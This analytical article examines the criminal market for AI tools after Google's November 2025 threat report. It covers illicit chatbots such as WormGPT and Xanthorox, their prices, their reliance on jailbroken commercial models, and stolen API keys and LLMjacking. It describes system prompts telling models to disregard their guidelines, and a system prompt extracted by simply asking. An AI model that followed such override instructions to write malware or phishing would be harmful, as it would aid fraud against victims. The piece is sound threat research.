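# The criminal market for AI tools in Google's November 2025 threat report

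## What the report says about the market

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks state-backed and criminal hackers, publishes a series of reports on how hackers use artificial intelligence. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November 2025, is part of that series. Most of it covers malware that queries AI models while it runs, hackers who posed as students or competition players to get restricted answers from Google's Gemini assistant, and groups backed by North Korea, Iran and China that used Gemini at every stage of their operations. One short section, "Purpose-Built Tools and Services for Sale in Underground Forums", covers the criminal market. GTIG concludes that the market for AI tools matured in 2025, that sellers price these tools much as they price conventional ones, and that the tools can help criminals who have little skill or money.

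An underground forum is an online message board where criminals advertise, buy and discuss hacking tools, stolen data and services. XSS, BreachForums, Dread and Exploit.in are well-known examples, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Many of the AI products sold there run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text and code in response to written instructions. Companies train mainstream LLMs to refuse requests for help with crime, and a jailbreak is a way of getting an answer anyway. An illicit AI tool is a product that its seller advertises for criminal use. GTIG distinguishes these tools from the misuse of mainstream products, such as a fraudster persuading Gemini to draft a scam email.

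### Six advertised capabilities

GTIG follows posts, advertisements and related discussions about AI tools on English- and Russian-language forums. Google used this material to compile a table listing six capabilities that sellers advertise and how a criminal might use each.

The table lists two uses for image generation, including deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or video of people). One is creating material for phishing, which uses deceptive messages or websites to trick people into giving up credentials or money, or installing malware. The other is getting past "know your customer" checks, in which a bank or cryptocurrency exchange asks a new client to prove their identity, often with a document and a photograph. Malware generation means writing malicious software for a particular job or improving software the buyer already has. GTIG's category of phishing kits and phishing support includes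 writing the lures and sending them to more people. A phishing kit is a ready-made package, typically a copy of a real login page plus code that collects whatever the victim types.

The remaining entries describe more modest capabilities than their names suggest. GTIG describes "research and reconnaissance" only as quick research and summaries on cybersecurity concepts or general topics, though the term would normally include studying a target before an attack. Technical support and code generation means expanding a skill set or producing code, which any programmer can do with an ordinary coding assistant. "Vulnerability exploitation" means finding public research and searching for flaws that others have already described, rather than breaking into computers, as the name suggests. GTIG does not write that any advertised tool discovers new flaws, and the summary at the top of the report uses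 the milder phrase "vulnerability research". The distinction matters because the software's maker has usually issued a fix for a known flaw, so the attacker depends on victims who have not installed it, whereas a newly discovered flaw may have no fix.

A mainstream chatbot will do much of the work on this list for anyone, at least when the request looks innocent, and criminals seem to have noticed. In *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, Toni Gidwani, a security engineering manager at GTIG, gave MSSP Alert details about the forums that GTIG left out of the published section. Forum users often compared illicit models with commercial ones on ease of use, performance, accessibility and price. Those conversations pointed to "continued reliance on legitimate AI services", which Gidwani attributed to how widespread and well regarded those services are. The trade in purpose-built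 tools is therefore only part of criminal AI use, and quite possibly the smaller part.

### Marketing and pricing

Google reports that sellers advertised almost every notable tool as able to support phishing campaigns. This is unsurprising, since LLMs are best at fluent and persuasive writing, and a seller can provide that with nearly any model, while working malware is harder to deliver.

Many sellers also copied the way legitimate AI companies market their models, promising more efficient workflows and offering guidance to prospective customers. Gidwani told MSSP Alert that sellers also emphasized customer support, tools with many uses, and "uncensored outputs".

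GTIG found that many developers offered a free version with advertisements and sold tiered subscriptions. The higher tiers added image generation, API access and Discord access. An API lets a buyer's own program send requests to the model, so a criminal could, for instance, produce messages in bulk without typing each request into a chat window. Customers of commercial services do this with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill. Discord is a chat platform, and GTIG does not explain whether access there means using the tool through it, joining a customer community, or both.

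GTIG compares this arrangement to that of "conventional tools", which in context seems to mean the hacking tools that criminals were already selling to one another. Music-streaming services use a similar arrangement. A free version lets a curious beginner try a tool without paying, which affects who can get in. GTIG quotes no prices, though other researchers have collected them.

### The baseline for "matured"

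GTIG had described an earlier stage of this market ten months before calling it mature. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) came out on January 29, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research and content* (2025). Nearly all of it is about government-backed groups' use of Gemini, but in a short passage on financially motivated criminals, GTIG wrote that forum posts throughout 2023 and 2024 indicated a "burgeoning market for nefarious versions of LLMs".

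The products in that passage were sold mainly on their lack of safeguards. Sellers boasted of customised or jailbroken models that would write malware or discuss any topic without limits. GTIG's two examples were FraudGPT, which its sellers advertised on Telegram as having no limitations, and WormGPT, an "uncensored" model with an emphasis on privacy. GTIG's evidence that anyone had used such a tool came from media reports, which indicated that criminals had used WormGPT to write more convincing messages for business email compromise. In this fraud, the criminal typically poses as an executive or a supplier and asks for a payment.

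By November the emphasis had moved to multifunctional tools, with tiers of service and something like a sales department. "Matured" is a fair word for that change, but it is a judgement about the character of the advertisements rather than a measurement. GTIG gives no number of tools for either date, so the word could mean more products, more buyers, better products, or just more polished advertising.

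Some signs of maturity also predate 2025. HEAL Security's *List of AI Tools Promoted by Threat Actors in Underground Forums*, a repost that mixes GTIG's findings with material from elsewhere, lists monthly fees for WormGPT and FraudGPT, both of which it traces to July 2023. If that is right, the market had subscriptions from the start, and only the free versions and extra tiers could be new. GTIG does not say which parts of the pricing changed in 2025 and which were already in place.

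### Three strengths of one claim

A barrier to entry here means the skill, money and time a person needs to commit a given crime. Google made its claim about that barrier several times on 5 November 2025, more strongly in some places than in others.

In the body of the section, Google states that forum tools "can enable low-level actors" to increase the frequency, scope, efficacy and complexity of their intrusions, despite limited technical skill and funds. This describes a possible effect. In the report's key findings, GTIG describes the tools as "lowering the barrier to entry for less sophisticated actors", which presents the effect as already under way. Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, went further in that day's *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter for security executives. Joyce (2025) wrote that the arrival of these tools "has lowered the barrier to entry"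 for criminals who lack sophistication and resources, which presents the effect as an accomplished fact.

The evidence is the same in all three, but the conclusion in the newsletter is stronger than the one in the section. Other accounts also went further than the section. In a short announcement of the report, Google called the tools "sophisticated", a word that GTIG does not apply to them in the section. HEAL Security wrote that such tools let people with limited expertise run operations that once took years of training. It also wrote that GTIG had "high confidence" in its forecast for the market, but GTIG gave no confidence level for it.

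Google's claim also became stronger between January and November. The January report described generative AI as a learning and productivity aid that let less skilled hackers develop tools faster and adopt existing techniques, but said current LLMs on their own were unlikely to give anyone breakthrough capabilities. In November, GTIG reused much of this passage in a section about writing code, including the comparison with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two established hacking toolkits. But it now said lower-level hackers had the opportunity to "develop sophisticated tooling" "regardless of technical acumen or language proficiency". The passage is about generative AI in general, not the products on forums. The example that follows it is APT41, a Chinese state-backed group with a long record, so it doesn't show what a novice can do.

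To support "can enable", someone would have to give the tools to people with little skill and see whether they get further than they would without them. Supporting "has lowered" takes stronger evidence, that people now commit a kind of crime they could not commit before they had these tools. GTIG presents neither kind of evidence in the section, so support for the claim has to come from tests and criminal cases elsewhere.

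### Countermeasures and forecast

In the newsletter, Joyce pairs each finding with what Google is doing about it. Where hackers misused Gemini, Google disabled their accounts and other assets, and used what it learned to strengthen the model and the classifiers that screen requests. Joyce concedes that, for the forum market, there are "no direct mitigations" to prevent criminals from developing their own AI tools. Google can gather intelligence to disrupt their operations, which includes watching the marketplace.

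The concession is easy to understand for a tool that runs a downloaded model on the seller's own computers, since Google has no account there to close. It applies less to a wrapper, which is a product sold as its own AI model that actually passes requests to someone else's. The company providing the underlying model can cut a wrapper off, at least until the seller opens another account. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a prominent forum product, was a wrapper.

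GTIG ends the section by predicting that financially motivated criminals and others in the underground will continue adding AI tools to their operations, and that AI-enabled activity will become commonplace. It bases this on the tools becoming more accessible and on increasing discussion of AI on the forums.

GTIG's later statements fit the forecast. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers' transition to "industrial-scale" use of generative models. The headline of Woollacott's September article, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity* (2026), came from Google's own researchers. The 16 November edition, also titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), opens with hackers moving beyond basic prompting to agentic frameworks, software that lets AI models plan and carry out many steps with little human direction.

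These assessments come from the same organisation that made the forecast, so they are a weak check on it. They also cover AI use in general. The forecast could come true while the market for purpose-built tools stayed small, if criminals commonly used Gemini, ChatGPT and freely downloadable models instead of buying tools on forums.

### The limits of advertisements as evidence

An advertisement is good evidence of what a seller claims and thinks buyers want, but poor evidence that the product works or that anybody bought it. Criminal sellers have reason to exaggerate, and their customers have no consumer protection. Sophos looked at four prominent forums and marketplaces in 2023 and found several imitators of WormGPT and FraudGPT, with names such as EvilGPT and DarkGPT. It also found forum members alleging that some of these products were scams. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal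 AI* argues that criminal AI has moved from experiment to industry, but cautions that products still often do less than their branding suggests, citing DevilGPT as an example.

GTIG's section gives readers little basis for judging how much to discount what it describes. It contains no count of tools or advertisements, no prices, no sales figures and no names of forums, and GTIG does not report having tested any product. It refers to "almost every notable tool" without saying how many tools that covers or what makes a tool notable. The survey leaves out forums in other languages, and GTIG does not mention whether it followed sellers onto Telegram, where FraudGPT had found its customers.

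Google may have good reasons for withholding some details, since an intelligence team that names the forums it watches risks losing access to them. But other researchers have published more. The study that Help Net Security covered drew on 163 discussion threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors. These figures do not show whether a tool works, but they would let another researcher repeat the study a year later and see whether the discussion has grown, which is the kind of comparison needed to support a word like "matured".

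## What is sold and what it costs

GTIG did not say how to tell a mature market from a young one, but some checkable signs are the number of sellers, the range of products, tiered pricing, customer support, repeat customers and how long brands last. Researchers have counted listings, bought products and traced payments since 2023, so the market in 2025 can be compared with earlier years.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

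A forum seller called "Last" announced WormGPT in March 2023 and released it that June. It sold for €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for around €5,000, according to Simonovich (2025) in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*. The developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid. By then WormGPT blocked some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, but "Last" was still telling forum users that it would write malware most antivirus programs missed.

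WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day the interview appeared. Its developers blamed the media attention. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* quotes their closing notice, in which they described the product as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and conceded that a well-known jailbreak would work as well or better. One forum user complained that their licence had stopped working, and others alleged that the whole project had been a scam. The next day, according to SOCRadar, a seller was offering Evil-GPT for ten dollars as the best alternative to WormGPT.

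FraudGPT appeared on 22 July 2023 at $200 a month, $1,000 for six months or $1,700 a year, The Hacker News (2023) reported. Its seller claimed more than 3,000 confirmed sales and reviews, according to Tech Newsday (2023). Even at the one-month price, 3,000 sales would have brought in $600,000 within about ten days, so the seller either invented the number or included sales of other goods. Netenrich, the security company that discovered the advertisement, noted that the seller had traded on several dark-web marketplaces. It assumed the seller had moved to Telegram because of exit scams, in which a marketplace's operators vanish with their customers' money.

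A seller with almost the same username also advertised DarkBERT and several similar chatbots in a single post, which disappeared after a week. Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote in *Surging Hype* that the offer was probably a scam.

### The first systematic count

The main academic measurement comes from Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, their name for malicious services that run on LLMs. They searched nine forums and marketplaces for 145 keywords related to language models and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. After filtering with GPT-4 and checking by hand, they had 25 listings for 14 services from 11 vendors. The paper's headline total of 212 also includes 198 chatbots that people had built on two public hosting sites and were not selling on forums.

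Only about one in 500 listings from the keyword search advertised a criminal AI service. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports a similar ratio from a different method, a search of three forums for the names of uncensored models. That search returned 16,106 listings, of which 32 were relevant, and 20 of those promoted an application. In the other 12, users explained how to run such a model at home as an alternative to the commercial products.

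Eight of Lin and colleagues' 14 services charged by the month, from about $65 to $199. Two charged by the message, two had a single price in dollars and two took a forum's own tokens. Three offered a free trial copy. The researchers concluded that AI tools were cheaper than conventional malware, because a worm on sale for $399 cost twice as much as the most expensive AI service. That comparison overstates the AI tools' price advantage, because it uses only one worm and compares the price of a finished program with a monthly fee. Two months of the most expensive chatbot cost $398, and the customer still had to get it to produce working code.

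The study's estimate of WormGPT's revenue, $28,325 in under two months, looks wrong. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses, totaling 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether. They valued the bitcoin at $26,783, which implies about $111,000 per coin, but bitcoin traded below $32,000 all that summer. They valued the ether at $1,542, or about $640 per coin, far below the market price. Both figures look like the price of one whole coin, not multiplied by the number of coins received. Multiplying gives a total of about $10,200, or $121 per payment, which is much closer to the advertised monthly fee than the $337 implied by the published total.

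Some buyers may have received nothing for that money. The payments continued until 12 September, five weeks after WormGPT closed, and its sales site was still up in June 2024. Lin and colleagues paid for ten services and received access to seven. They never received access to BLACKHATGPT or the two most famous services, WormGPT and FraudGPT.

They then tested nine services with 31 requests from the sellers' demonstrations, mostly for malicious code. About two thirds of the code responses from EscapeGPT and DarkGPT compiled, meaning a computer could turn them into a program, compared with 5% for XXXGPT. WolfGPT's phishing emails were all readable, and two thirds got past a spam filter. Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did worse on most measures than Evil-GPT at $10.

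The services did badly on harder tasks. When asked to exploit two known software flaws, they produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. The researchers also showed emails to 83 people, who recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails that predated these models. The services were built on 2023 models, and mainstream models have improved greatly since then, so a similar test today could give quite different results.

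### Prices in 2025 and 2026

By late September 2025, a tool was again being sold under the WormGPT name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the service, WormGPT 4, had four payment plans, with features that included faster responses and the full source code. The team asked it for a simple ransomware script and received one that worked. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, who may not all have bought the service. Unit 42 also tried KawaiiGPT, a free tool whose maker reported more than 500 registered users.

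Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) covers products on sale in the first half of 2026. APEX AI costs $100 a month, which its seller calls a temporary starting price. The seller also warns in the advertisement that serious work still requires skill with AI. MessiahGPT's first 50 queries are free, after which prices start at $8 a month. Trellix gives no price for Metamorphic Crypter, which disguises malware so that antivirus programs do not recognise it. Its seller claims that AI varies the disguise each time. Trellix did not confirm that APEX AI consistently works as advertised, or that MessiahGPT's makers trained their own model, as they claim.

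The security company Resecurity tested another recent product, DIG AI. According to Dataconomy, the tool produced working malicious code, but tasks such as disguising code took three to five minutes because the operators were short of computing power.

The table gives the sellers' advertised prices, which are not necessarily what customers paid.

| Product | Date | Advertised function | Price | Billing period | Source |
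|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | June 2023 | Uncensored chatbot for malware and other illegal uses | €60–100; €550 | Month; year | Simonovich |
| FraudGPT | July 2023 | Phishing emails, cracking tools, card fraud | $200; $1,000; $1,700 | Month; six months; year | The Hacker News |
| Evil-GPT | August 2023 | Cheap alternative to WormGPT | $10 | Single payment | Lin and colleagues |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | Uncensored chatbot | $50; $110; $175; $220 | Month; three months; year; lifetime | Unit 42 |
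| Xanthorox | 2025 | Uncensored chatbot and coding agent | $300 | Month | Trend Micro |
| APEX AI | April 2026 | Hacking, card fraud, programming | $100 | Month | Trellix |
| MessiahGPT | First half of 2026 | Malware, phishing kits, fraud guides | From $8 | Month | Trellix |

WormGPT 4 costs $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access. ChatGPT Plus, a standard subscription to a mainstream assistant, costs $20 a month, or $240 for a year, so even lifetime access to WormGPT 4 costs less than a year of ChatGPT Plus. It also costs less than five monthly payments for WormGPT 4. A lifetime plan at this price would be unwise if the seller expected customers to stay for years, because answering their requests costs money for as long as the service runs. The price makes more sense if the seller expects the service to close or customers to lose interest soon.

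These prices show no clear trend. A month of WormGPT 4 costs a quarter of what FraudGPT cost in 2023, but Xanthorox costs more than either. Sources disagree even on the price of FraudGPT within a single summer. Lin and colleagues recorded it at €90 a month, less than half the price in other reports. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) treats all such prices as indicative only, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them.

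### Why the counts disagree

Security companies have published much larger numbers than the academics. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, searched 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reported that, according to Cynthia Kaiser, who runs Halcyon's ransomware research, posts about AI tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026. Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts for the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). The two companies can't be measuring the same thing, and neither counts products.

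One product can appear in many posts. Kaiser described sellers who run a website, a Telegram bot and a forum thread at once, so that the others stay open if one closes. In Lin and colleagues' data, one vendor posted 11 of the 25 listings. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) records an advertisement for Apex AI on one forum on 12 April 2026, and Trellix found the name on two others. One of those sellers used a different username and described a version that buyers run themselves. Trellix called the two sellers "possibly related", so researchers could reasonably count one product or two.

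Listings also outlast the services they advertise, so counting them can make the market look healthier than it is. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings Lin and colleagues studied were still up, but only four of the nine services they had tested still worked. Three had stopped working when OpenAI retired the models they depended on.

Reused names cause the opposite problem by making several products look like one. Simonovich found two unrelated sellers offering their own WormGPT in October 2024 and February 2025, one of them with about 7,500 members in its Telegram channel. Rapid7 found that the modern versions share no code with the original and compares the name to a generic trademark. Trend Micro found another operation using the name and doubts its claim to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026)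 calls WormGPT the market leader among chatbots of this kind, but competing sellers use that name.

The apparent growth also depends on the starting year. Group-IB (2026) reports that first posts about AI on the dark web rose 371% between 2019 and 2025. But Group-IB also found that interest peaked in 2023, with over 300,000 replies, and Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops* gives Group-IB's figure for 2025 as nearly 300,000, so the number of replies hardly changed between those years.

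Most of these companies sell defences against the threat they are measuring. Trellix ends its report by recommending a Trellix product, and Unit 42 advertises a security assessment near the top of its article. This is a reason to check their descriptions against their data, but not to dismiss the data. Rapid7 and Sophos also sell security products, yet their accounts are among the more sceptical. Academics can exaggerate too. Lin and colleagues called the WormGPT revenue "staggering" when it was probably closer to $10,000.

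### Signs of maturity

The range of products has widened. The services in Lin and colleagues' 2023 sample wrote malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. Halcyon's 2026 categories also include voice and video deepfakes for fraud, stolen AI accounts and an AI call centre that works in 25 languages and plays background office noise. Part of the difference is that Lin and colleagues studied only services built on language models. Sancho and Ciancaglini had also found several deepfake tools on sale by 2024.

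Tiered pricing is easy to find but not new. FraudGPT offered three billing periods in July 2023, WormGPT offered a premium installation, and other sellers gave away trial copies. The free versions and paid plans of 2025 are therefore weak evidence that the market matured that year.

Some sellers also appear to offer customer support. Over five weeks, Trellix watched the seller of Metamorphic Crypter release updates, receive a public review, argue with a customer over support and turn away malware that the product could not disguise. Group-IB found vendors copying the customer service of legitimate software firms. Most of this evidence comes from 2026, and nobody has measured how many sellers in 2023 did the same.

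Nobody seems to have repeated a count of sellers using the same method, so *Malla*'s figure of 11 vendors for 2023 has no comparable figure for 2025. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found developers advertising new crime-focused models on most of the major forums until late 2024. If those advertisements then became rarer, the market may have settled around fewer sellers, or sellers may have lost interest.

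There is almost no evidence that customers buy again. Lin and colleagues do not say whether any of the 84 payments came from returning buyers. Trellix infers that DarkGPT must earn enough to justify its repeated advertisements, but posting on Telegram costs very little. According to Briefly, Group-IB found several vendors charging from $30 a month, with more than 1,000 users between them. If 1,000 users paid that minimum, the vendors would together take in about $30,000 a month, which is small by the standards of legitimate software businesses.

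Researchers disagree most about how long sellers last. Trend Micro argued in January 2026 that the market had consolidated around a few established sellers with staying power. Five months later, Rapid7 warned against mistaking it for a "stable or fully mature criminal market" and described many services as short-lived, deceptive or opportunistic rebrands. Rapid7's account fits the known products better. Trend Micro discusses WormGPT and Xanthorox at most length. WormGPT's current sellers almost certainly have no connection with the original, and Trend Micro itself calls Xanthorox relatively new. FraudGPT was still on sale in 2026, but Rapid7 found that its underlying technology had changed, so it was no longer the product that launched in 2023.

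## What runs behind the advertised tools

Privacy is a large part of what Xanthorox's developer promises customers for $300 a month. The developer claims to have built the models and to run them on dedicated servers, without relying on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. That would matter to a criminal because a commercial provider can inspect and record requests and close the account. If the seller runs the model, only the seller can do those things.

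### Xanthorox

The developer announced Xanthorox on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on dark-web forums in February 2025. It also had a public website, documentation on GitHub and video tutorials on YouTube, where the developer presented it as a tool for ethical hacking and security research.

Xanthorox was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI", but Google reported in February 2026 that it ran on several third-party and commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini. The developer had connected these products with free open-source software. Requests from customers who thought they were avoiding the big AI companies were therefore going to those companies.

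Google disabled every account and project it could link to Xanthorox but did not report whether the service stopped working. Gemini was only one of the products behind Xanthorox, so the developer could presumably have kept using the others.

Trend Micro's researchers reached much the same conclusion by using the product. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo report in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* that they obtained its system prompt simply by asking for it. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before any customer types anything. Much of this one told the model to disregard guidelines and moral constraints. That is odd for a model the developer supposedly built and controlled, because anyone who wants an uncensored model can download one free and has no safeguards to override.

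When the researchers asked which model they were talking to, the chatbot repeatedly named Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's servers. This is weak evidence on its own, because chatbots are often wrong about what they are. The researchers' guess at the exact version is even weaker, because they based it on how much text the chatbot claimed it could handle. But Google, which could check its own systems, confirmed to Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been using its models.

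The product wrote two pieces of malicious code that the researchers judged readable and effective, but it could not reach the internet and had no information about fairly recent software flaws. The only customisation the researchers could detect removed safeguards and gave the chatbot a flirtatious personality, so its technical ability came entirely from the underlying model. The terms of service banned customers from making phishing sites, although phishing was the use GTIG saw advertised most often across the market.

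Sancho and colleagues suggest that some of these limits come from depending on Google. Google could more easily notice and shut down a chatbot that browsed criminal websites or was trained on obviously criminal material. That is plausible, though a developer might also have left out these features to cut corners.

GTIG concluded from the case that criminals "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones such as Gemini, but Xanthorox is the only product it named in support. Google is also much more likely to discover tools that use Gemini than tools that don't, since a criminal who runs a private model on a rented server leaves no trace in Google's records. Examinations of other products therefore test the conclusion better than more evidence from Google would.

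### WormGPT and downloadable models

Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two of the products that took over the WormGPT name. One was a wrapper that sent requests to Grok, the commercial model from Elon Musk's xAI, with added instructions to override its safeguards. The other ran on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI. That product's system prompt mentioned Mixtral, which is better evidence than a chatbot's description of itself because the seller presumably wrote the prompt. The original WormGPT of 2023 ran on GPT-J, a small free model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021.

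None of these sellers had trained a model from scratch, so the first half of GTIG's conclusion holds up. The second half needs a qualification, because a seller can use an existing model without relying on a commercial provider. Mixtral and GPT-J are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CyberScoop reported that products like WormGPT usually come from open-source models and other toolsets. Simonovich did not establish where the Mixtral version was running, though. If the seller rented it from a hosting company, that company could still have cut it off.

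Interest in open-weight models seems to be growing. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests, and some removed the safety training themselves.

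Commercial models still appeal to criminals. Jailbreaking remained the biggest AI topic on the forums that Bitsight followed, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters over the same months. Some of that discussion may concern open-weight models, which also refuse requests until someone alters them, but its growth is hard to explain if criminals were giving up on ChatGPT and its competitors. Sancho and colleagues argued that models on a criminal's own machines could not match the big providers on performance or cost. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since, so the performance gap is smaller, but the hardware for a large model is still expensive. A shortage of computing power made DIG AI slow when Resecurity tested it.

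Mentions of branded chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT fell 8.7% in Bitsight's sample while AI-related discussion as a whole grew 45%, so their share of the discussion fell by more than a third. Mentions don't measure sales, and people may keep paying for a product after they stop talking about it. A breach of a WormGPT service earlier in 2026 exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users, including payment data. The original developer claimed only about 200 customers in 2023, though it isn't clear how many of the 19,000 had paid.

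### Where wrappers get their access

Renting someone else's model causes two problems for the seller of a wrapper. The provider generally charges per request while customers pay a flat monthly fee, so a heavy user can cost the seller more than they pay. The provider can also close the account, which cuts off every customer at once. Stolen API keys solve the first problem because their owners get the bill. A steady supply of keys eases the second, and the requests are harder to spot among the owners' normal traffic.

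Google's February report described a "thriving black market" in stolen keys and unauthorised access. Thieves take many of the keys from open-source AI programs with well-known security weaknesses, including some that are popular in countries that censor AI services. Google did not report that Xanthorox used stolen keys. It closed accounts and projects associated with the product, so the developer may have signed up for some of them.

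Theft is only one source of access. In May, Google described hackers who registered accounts automatically, used up the free trials and discarded the accounts. Others pooled several accounts behind a relay, which spreads the cost and makes any one user's activity harder to see. The groups Google named in this part of the report have links to China, and one mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia. Forum customers therefore compete with state-backed hackers for the same access.

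Google also reported that in March criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects other software to several AI providers. It warned that the attack could expose a large number of AI keys but gave no estimate.

By autumn, the evidence concerned whole cloud accounts rather than keys. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarised GTIG's report of 8 September, which found that demand for compromised AI accounts was growing and that prices had more than doubled during 2026. In one case, an intruder used a leaked GitHub credential to set up AI services and powerful computers inside the victim's cloud account, then tried to obtain more processors.

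This is LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials or cloud accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense, often to resell the access. Researchers first documented it in mid-2024, according to the security company Sysdig. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, covers cases in finance, retail, technology and transport. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report's findings that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day at some victims and reached $1 million at some before anyone revoked the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims had never used the AI services, which the intruders had switched on.

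In these cases, GTIG saw some criminals break in and others run what it calls "LLM Mixers", services that combine stolen access from many victims and resell it by subscription. Pillar Security, which is independent of Google, had earlier found a similar arrangement. Its decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, Techzine reported. The researchers traced them to three connected operators who found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them.

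MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool that Bitsight found on a restricted forum, works without a reseller. Customers supply their own stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys. The seller hosts no model, so it has no AI bill to pay and no provider account to lose. The seller claims that the tool produced 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which Bitsight could not verify. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling keys specifically to run such tools.

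### Steep discounts and rising prices

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, discussed this trade with the *Financial Times* in September 2026. According to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, a Chinese-language account of the interview, dark-web markets sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Individual ChatGPT and Claude plans cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would reduce to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account.

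The table compares three other, less generous offers with official prices. Providers charge programmers by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one.

| Offer | Official price | Resale price | Discount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top individual plan, at the largest reported discount | $200 a month | $6 a month | 97% | 龙 |
| Jet Night, unlimited plan | $100–250 a month | About $60 a month | 40–76% | Markovic |
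| GLM through the reseller CloseRouter | $1.12 per million input tokens | $0.053 per million input tokens | 95% | Pogorelec |

GLM is an open-weight model, so a reseller can run it without paying its developer. The CloseRouter price therefore does not prove theft.

Jet Night, one of the LLM Mixers in GTIG's November report, is a clearer case. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that GTIG believes the service can make a profit at $60 only by using stolen keys. It also reports that one of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 requests on a victim's account in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill. By comparison, Group-IB counted just over 1,000 users for several sellers of criminal chatbots combined.

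The million dollars is the victim's loss, and the reseller's income was probably a small fraction of it. A Jet Night customer can run up thousands of dollars of usage for a $60 fee, so adding up victims' bills would greatly exaggerate the size of the market.

Stolen accounts can still sell at a 97% discount after the reported more than doubling of resale prices, because the discount compares the resale price with the official price, while the increase compares it with the resale price some months earlier. Suppose a stolen account with an official price of $200 sold for $3 in January and $6 in September. Its price doubled, but the discount only shrank from 98.5% to 97%. At $12, the buyer would still save 94%. The 97% is also a maximum, while the reported increase describes the marketplaces more generally, so the two figures may not refer to the same accounts.

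Stolen access is cheap partly because the seller doesn't pay for the computing and the buyer may lose the account at any moment. It is less clear why prices have risen. GTIG cites growing demand, and agentic tools probably add to it because they send many more requests than a person typing into a chat window. Faster bans could also raise prices by making working accounts scarcer. Hultquist is concerned about the effect on defenders, who pay full price for computing power that attackers get for much less.

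This trade shows clearer signs of maturity than the branded chatbots do. It has specialised suppliers, resellers and replacement guarantees, and Jet Night announces its outages on Telegram. However, most of the evidence dates from 2026, so it cannot confirm what GTIG wrote about forum tools in November 2025. If those tools resembled Xanthorox and the WormGPT variants, the market had by then matured mostly in how it sold them. Sellers had brands and price plans, but they depended on models that other people had built and, in many cases, could cut off.

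### What a provider can cut off

Google closed the accounts that Xanthorox's seller had opened, but closing a wrapper's accounts works only until its seller opens new ones. This is why disposable and pooled accounts are useful to sellers. Google recommends that providers look for the network traffic of known relay services, which could expose many pooled accounts at once.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with because they belong to legitimate customers. Closing the account would punish the victim, so someone has to notice the misuse and revoke the key. Revoking keys does hurt resellers. Markovic reports that Jet Night's outages probably happened when victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys, but the service came back, presumably with other victims' keys.

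Much of the defence therefore falls to the companies that hold the accounts. Sugue lists GTIG and Mandiant's advice, including spending caps, keys that work only with particular models, stronger login checks and searches for keys that programmers have accidentally published. A spending cap limits the bill and leaves the reseller less to sell, though it doesn't prevent the theft. The advice also applies to companies that don't use AI, since an intruder can activate AI services on their accounts. Hultquist warned that intruders can hide more easily in the months after a company installs AI systems, because staff expect usage to jump.

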